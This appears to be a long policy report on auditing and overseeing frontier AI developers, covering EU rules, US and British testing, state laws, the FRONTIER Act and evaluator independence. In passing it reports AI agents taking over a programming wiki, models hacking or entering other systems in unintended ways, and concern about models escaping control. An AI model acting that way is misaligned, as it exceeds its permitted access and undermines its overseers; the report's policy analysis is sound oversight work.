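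OpenAI filed an incident report about the programming wiki that its agents had taken over. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, two days after OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the episode. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Cornelißen cited reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. The filing also does not establish whether the Act required OpenAI to report the episode.

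### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it does not require them to hire outside evaluators. The expectation that they do so comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

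A signatory to that chapter commits to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, as part of the full risk assessment before release. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

One of the chapter's two exceptions lets a developer skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been evaluated. To show this, the developer has to compare the two models' benchmark scores and check for differences in design, capabilities or safeguards that could increase the risk. A minor update might qualify, but a model with much greater capabilities should not. The developer makes the comparison itself, at least initially, so it could avoid the outside check by interpreting "similarly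 safe" generously.

A developer may also go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because few organisations can test frontier models, this exception could matter, especially for developers that release models often.

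Evaluators should receive enough access, information, time and resources to do the work properly. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most risks and methods. It also bars the developer from storing or analysing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

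Much of this depends on what counts as "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Code for not specifying what the term means in practice, and notes that external evaluators often get limited access and little time. In a dispute over access to the weights, a developer and an evaluator could each cite the Code in support of their position.

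The Code asks developers to give a suitable number of external evaluators continuing free access to a model after its release, again with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. It protects the evaluators from retaliation if they follow certain rules, and normally lets a developer delay publication of the evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them.

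The AI Office has begun to work out the details. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be. In November, another *Call for participants* announced a workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. Its questions include what access embedded evaluators should have, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The Code does not currently require embedded evaluation, and the Commission has not yet decided what good embedded evaluation would involve.

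### The record of the Digital Services Act

Four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge the AI Act's powers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has a longer record. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and have applied to the first of these services since August 2023.

These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor is entitled to relevant data, access to premises and answers to questions. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. It must publish the audit report and may remove confidential material from it, but it must send regulators the full version with its reasons for the removals. The AI Act has no equivalent yearly audit for general-purpose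 models.

The first audit reports appeared in November 2024. By then the Commission had been investigating X, the social network owned by Musk, for eleven months and had sent the company preliminary findings, so the audits cannot have prompted that case. They may still help to detect other breaches, but the Commission would have acted later against X if it had waited for them.

The DSA also gives researchers access to platform data. Eligible researchers can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on a platform. Vetted researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks if a national regulator approves the request. A platform may object that it lacks the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way of providing what the researchers need. This is a useful model for disputes with AI developers, because a platform cannot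 refuse on grounds of secrecy without offering an alternative. The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law.

The Commission's powers under the DSA are stronger in some respects than those in the AI Act. It can inspect a platform's premises, copy records and require explanations of its algorithms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or 1% for offences such as giving misleading information or refusing an inspection. Periodic penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

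Even so, the first decision that a platform had broken the law came more than two years after the strictest rules began to apply. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users about whether accounts were verified, that X's advertisement archive was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and its procedure for granting access created unnecessary barriers.

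Researchers therefore waited two years for a ruling on data that was already public. A similar delay would be more damaging in a dispute over a frontier model, because the developer would probably replace the model several times before the ruling. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data.

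The US government condemned the decision, and in December 2025 it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission still opened another investigation in January 2026, into X's use of the AI model Grok. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February. A regulator considering a large fine against an American AI developer therefore has to expect pressure from the US government as well as a lawsuit.

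The Commission moved much faster when it threatened to suspend a product. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later, and by August had made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The case suggests that the AI Office could get quicker results from interim measures and binding commitments than from fines, although a developer might fight harder for its main model than TikTok did for a new programme that was probably easy to give up. A developer that refused to settle could also test in court whether the AI Act allows interim measures.

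## Audit duties and government testing in the United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has given a regulator the European Commission's standing power to demand a developer's documents, test its models and fine it for refusing. Three American states have passed laws that make developers publish safety information, and one of them, Illinois, will also require yearly outside audits from January 2028. Until then, outside audits and government tests in both countries depend on what the companies agree to.

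| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Companies covered | Outside reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What becomes public | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Auditor hired by the company | Not specified in the dated commitments | Not specified in the dated commitments | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor, yearly | Access under rules in the law | Audit results, safety framework, model reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
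| California SB 53 (in force) | Same revenue threshold for the main duties | None required | The state receives incident reports | Safety framework, model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same revenue threshold for the main duties | None required | The state receives incident reports and ownership details | Safety framework, model reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
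| FRONTIER Act (bill in the House) | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summaries and redacted reports | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| US government testing (voluntary) | Companies with agreements | CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department | Models, including some early versions | Whatever the government publishes | None |
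| British government testing (voluntary) | Companies that cooperate | AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Whatever the institute publishes | None |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI of any kind, because Trump told federal agencies that day to use the phrase instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Accord has four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day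 of accelerating ambition*.

Trump posted a copy of the agreement online. Citing that copy, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that "independent auditors" would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. The auditors' job would be difficult because, as Cotra points out, nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control.

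The Accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. The White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

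The auditors will therefore arrive at least a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if a company lets its auditor criticise the draft standards, though the auditor would then be checking compliance with rules it had helped to write. Each company also sets its own standards, so six auditors could apply six different tests. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and people in the field still disagree about who is qualified to do one.

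A company that missed the deadlines would break a public promise to the president, but no law would penalise it. It could face a lawsuit if it misled customers or investors about having an auditor. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would sit on it.

### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

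All three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report on each new model before or when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

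Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm comparison, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), shows that all three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without supervision, or evading human control.

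Neither California nor New York requires AI developers to undergo an independent audit. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, then overhauled it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York also makes large developers register, name responsible contacts and pay towards the cost of administering the law, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

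Disclosure still helps outside reviewers. If a published framework promises that outsiders will test each model, journalists and employees can ask whether they did. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that state disclosure rules can have effects across the country, since anyone can read the documents. But a state official can notice a missing document much more easily than a false one. All three states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, yet an official who receives only the company's account may have no reason to doubt it. An employee could report a false statement, and California protects some who do, but New York's law has no provisions for whistleblowers.

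Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, with broad support from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

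Under Illinois law, each large developer will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and access, and for publishing the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that developers must also state how far, if at all, outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks.

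The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping one might be no higher than the price of the audit. Frontier developers are more likely to comply to avoid a public lawsuit than to avoid the fine, particularly if they are selling shares or seeking government contracts.

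The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very powerful model and use it only for its own research. Its revenue would be too low for Illinois to require an audit, even though internal use can be dangerous.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal audit duty exists only as a proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, by 17 September, committees had approved eleven AI bills but none had reached the House floor. By early December there was no public sign that the House had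 voted on the FRONTIER Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold as the states. Every developer above it would have to report on new models and disclose serious incidents to the Commerce Department. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the department and pay for an independent audit each year. These criteria would cover some heavily funded laboratories that the Illinois threshold misses, but not a laboratory with almost no revenue.

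Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in this group.

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had substantially complied with its own framework, so a company could pass with a weak one, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough, including for models the company used only internally.

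Under the bill, a company has done enough when it has reduced catastrophic risk to the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. An IVO would thus have to estimate both the model's benefits to society and the chance that it causes a disaster, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company that expected its model to cure diseases could argue for accepting a high risk of catastrophe.

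The access rights are much clearer. Both the yearly auditor and the IVO could see unredacted documents, question staff and examine systems, as far as their work reasonably required. The IVO would also monitor the company continuously, which comes close to embedded evaluation, though the bill does not give IVO staff a permanent place on the premises. The company could require the yearly auditor to read documents on site and forbid copying them. Its restrictions on an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

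An IVO would report at least every six months and send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not delay bad news or negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it.

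A company that refused access to an IVO could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of the refusal, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. A 30-day refusal could cost up to $30 million, which is ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation but small for a company with more than $5 billion in revenue.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that broke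 an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. Having an accountable official decide on the basis of the reviewer's evidence is sensible when that evidence is likely to be disputed.

The timetable is weaker. Yearly audits would begin a year after the bill became law, but companies would not need an IVO until a year after the department had licensed the first one able to do the work. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. If it found no applicant with enough expertise and independence from the industry, the IVO requirement, the most demanding part of the law, might not take effect for years.

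The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules, but only if that standard requires equally rigorous audits. A federal ban on state rules would override this arrangement. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, federal audits would start at about the same time as those in Illinois, so little would be lost at first. The larger loss would come later if federal enforcement proved lax, because the states could no longer fill the gap.

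### Testing by the US government

The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its staff test models under agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, described the agreements as collaboration on research into AI risks. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models before release.

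A separate framework for testing before release followed an executive order that Trump signed in June. The administration completed it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank. Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people whom officials have briefed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with the most advanced abilities that pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

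Thirty days is about as long as the EU's code of practice suggests for most outside evaluations. But the government reportedly asked for models as close to their finished form as possible. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the product people will use but leaves little time to change it. The model may also have been used internally for months before it is tested. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI are better in this respect because they cover early versions.

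Keeping the framework secret makes government testing hard to judge. If a company announces that the government has tested its model, outsiders can't check which dangers the testers looked for or how much they could see. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing legislation. There is good reason to hide some test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models qualify or what happens after a bad result.

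CAISI cannot block a model's release. If it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, and the developer would probably listen. But the company could still release the model unless another part of the government found a legal way to intervene.

The centre's own independence came into question on 8 November 2026, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Reporting to the White House might help the centre, because its warnings could reach people with the power to act on them. But an informal arrangement has no written terms, and the White House is also promoting the industry's rapid expansion. If a White House official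 asked the centre to delay or soften a finding, outsiders might never know.

The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this problem. A June draft would have written CAISI into law and had it certify the verification organisations, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July bill gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. That official would also serve an administration with an interest in the industry's growth, but would have to follow published rules and report to Congress every year.

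### Testing by the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute has also relied on cooperation. It is part of the government's technology department and has said from the start that it is not a regulator. Developers promised at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but the institute had no way to force them to do so, and Politico reported the following April that several had not yet given it access before release.

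Access improved as the institute built up its staff and its tests. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published the results. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network. It ran those tests with the models' safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the results showed what the models could do if someone removed or got around the safeguards.

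The British institute's expertise gives developers a reason to cooperate, since it may find dangers that their own staff have missed. They have less reason to cooperate when they expect an embarrassing result or are in a hurry. Even a serious finding does not oblige a company to delay a model. The institute can advise, publish and inform ministers, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model or keep one off the market.

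### An industry body or a law

Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic have each proposed stronger oversight. In July, Hassabis suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded largely by the firms it oversees. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business.

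An AI body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, could pay salaries closer to what developers pay and update its tests faster than a government department. Developers could start one without waiting for Congress. But FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most of them to join, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. If the AI body lacked similar legal backing, a developer could leave after a bad result. The members would also pay the examiners' wages and might have a common interest in lenient rules.

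In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for legislation that would mandate risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His system would apply during training as well as at release, and it would bind developers that did not want to take part, which an industry body without legal backing could not do. CAISSI or a new government agency would have to develop the ability to recognise dangerous training, and a mistaken order could set a company back by months.

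The two ideas are compatible. Congress could require developers to join an industry body, have a public agency supervise that body and let the government keep the power to stop training. The FRONTIER Act divides the work similarly, in that the government licenses private verifiers and the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, for instance by imposing costs that only established companies can afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help shape rules that its competitors had to follow.

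Whether the charge holds depends on whom the rules burden. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up below the spending thresholds would not have to be audited, and the Commerce Department could raise those thresholds but not lower them. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an audit costing a few million dollars. Amodei's waiting period would cost far more, but it would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including his own. The charge would be stronger if Congress required small developers, or anyone who releases a model's weights, to get a government licence.

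Capture can also happen without legislation. Smaller laboratories told Fortune they feared the testing framework would favour the large companies' closed models. Because the framework is unpublished, they cannot check which companies it favours, as anyone can with the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company at the White House when Trump announced the Accord. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Nothing suggests that the money bought lenient terms.

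## Choosing and paying reviewers so that they are independent

The White House Accord and the Illinois audit law both leave the developer to choose its own auditor and pay for the work.

Reviewers are independent if they can report bad news about a developer without losing anything by it. They may lose money, future work or access if they criticize the company. They may also have friends or a spouse there. If they share its staff's beliefs about which dangers matter, they will overlook the same things as the staff, even if nobody pressures them.

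### Safeguards and their costs

The most visible threat to reviewers' independence is financial. A contract can easily forbid fees that depend on the findings, and reviewers can sell or disclose any shares they hold in the developer. Accountants also watch how much of a firm's income comes from one client. Their international ethics code requires extra safeguards when a listed audit client supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees two years running. An evaluator that specialised in frontier AI could hardly stay below that threshold, because even if its income came equally from five developers, each would supply 20%.

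The alternative is a pooled fund that all the developers pay into and the reviewers draw their fees from, so that no reviewer depends on a single company. But if the developers control the fund, they can jointly cut off a reviewer they all dislike.

Reviewers paid a fixed fee may still go easy on a developer because they want to be invited back. This applies even to organisations that take no fees, since they cannot study unreleased models without the developer's permission. Reviewers risk less by writing a harsh report if a third party assigns them, or if the contract lets the company end the engagement only on stated grounds. But these arrangements also make it harder for the company to remove a reviewer who is careless with secrets or not very good. Rotation helps too, because a team that must leave after a few years has no contract renewal to lose. However, its replacement has to learn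 the company's systems from the beginning, and there are few replacements available.

The usual remedies for personal ties are disclosure, withdrawal from the particular review, and a cooling-off period after leaving a company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. PNAS uses this period for disclosure. A ban of the same length would currently reach back to December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would exclude nearly everyone with recent experience of building frontier models. A ban of a year or two, limited to reviews of the former employer, would exclude fewer of them.

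A shared outlook is the hardest threat to independence to deal with, because the people who hold it are sincere. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. The usual answer is to appoint several reviewers who disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of twelve evaluation organisations, asks developers to do this and to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ. However, each additional team needs access to secrets, and a developer with several reports can quote the most favourable one.

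### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on such safeguards comes from pollution control. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, each plant there with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant chose and paid.

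The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

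The study covered all 473 plants liable to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
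- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

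The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors also reported higher pollution under it. Better audit firms joining the scheme cannot explain this, because many firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution under the new one. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

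About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

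Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy payments helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without outside assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win more work. The old system already had certification and a limit on consecutive years, but these had not prevented the false reports.

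Gujarat's auditors earned too little to do the job. A generous fee lets an auditor look properly, but it also gives the auditor a reason not to if the client can take it away. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, and Andersen's partners discussed the possibility of fees growing to $100 million a year. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and set up a body to oversee auditors. It did not require companies to rotate audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this, and audited companies still pay their auditors.

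### Which features could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Each developer could pay a levy, based on its revenue or computing use, into a shared fund. The fund could then pay reviewers a fee agreed in advance, including the cost of running the models. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI raised the idea of pooled industry funding when asked how to finance audits on a large scale. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The levy would have to be compulsory, because there are so few contributors that one angry developer could remove a large share of the money by leaving.

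Random assignment is harder to apply to AI developers. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same work, but only a handful of organisations can review a frontier developer, and they have different skills. A team that knows how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon can't replace one that studies deception by AI agents. A random draw could also give a developer's secrets to an organisation in which a rival has invested. It would be better for an outside body to choose from a shortlist of qualified reviewers. The developer could object on stated grounds, such as weak security, but would have no veto, which is roughly how the European Commission appoints experts to test models.

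Re-checks suit anything that two people can measure separately. A second team could rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model, or reread a random sample of transcripts, without telling the first team which ones. The developer would have to keep that version available and give more people access. But a judgement about whether a model might one day escape human control cannot be checked against a measurement. If reviewers were paid for agreeing with a second reviewer on that question, they would earn the most by guessing what the second reviewer was going to write.

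Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator could shut them down. An honest report on an AI developer would put some of the same pressure on it in the European Union, where the Commission can restrict a model. In the United States, for now, the report would mostly have to work by embarrassing the developer. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the experiment with them, so the case for copying Gujarat's approach rests on the similarity of the incentives.

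### METR's funding and friends

METR relies on donations, but it refuses money from developers and from people who work at frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Even so, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

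Other evaluators have different rules. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but The Decoder reported that it had received donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described those donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows money from developers and their staff if it is disclosed. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It had done no paid evaluations. Employees may well give because they want their employer watched. But an evaluator that gets nearly a third of its income from one company's staff could lose funding if a damaging report made those donors poorer or angrier, a risk that METR's rule avoids.

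METR accepts free use of models from developers, for its general research as well as for testing. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that this is worth millions of dollars, and concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Free use is unavoidable in some form, since METR has to run a model to test it and someone has to pay for that. Credits for other research are closer to a gift. A pooled fund could pay for both, which would leave METR with less to lose in a dispute with a developer.

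Gyges also traced where the donations came from. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut that link, according to Gyges, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof.

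The personal ties are easier to establish because METR disclosed them. It wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can send METR away.

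*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives have similar doubts about the existing safety groups. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluate what models can do.

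Expertise is a good reason for METR to hire such people, but not to have them review their former employers. The spokesperson's answer about dates is relevant but incomplete as a general rule. People usually discuss a job before they take it, so evaluators should disclose job discussions as well as appointments, both their own and their spouse's.

METR's findings suggest that it was willing to criticise Anthropic. It reported new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring and thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. But Anthropic could accept those findings without giving up much. A report that forced it to delay an important model would be a harder test of METR's independence, and there has not yet been a public case of this.

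Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to oversee a company with thousands. This is mainly a capacity problem, and the new money should help. It also affects independence a little, because a small team has to rely more on the company's staff to tell it where to look.

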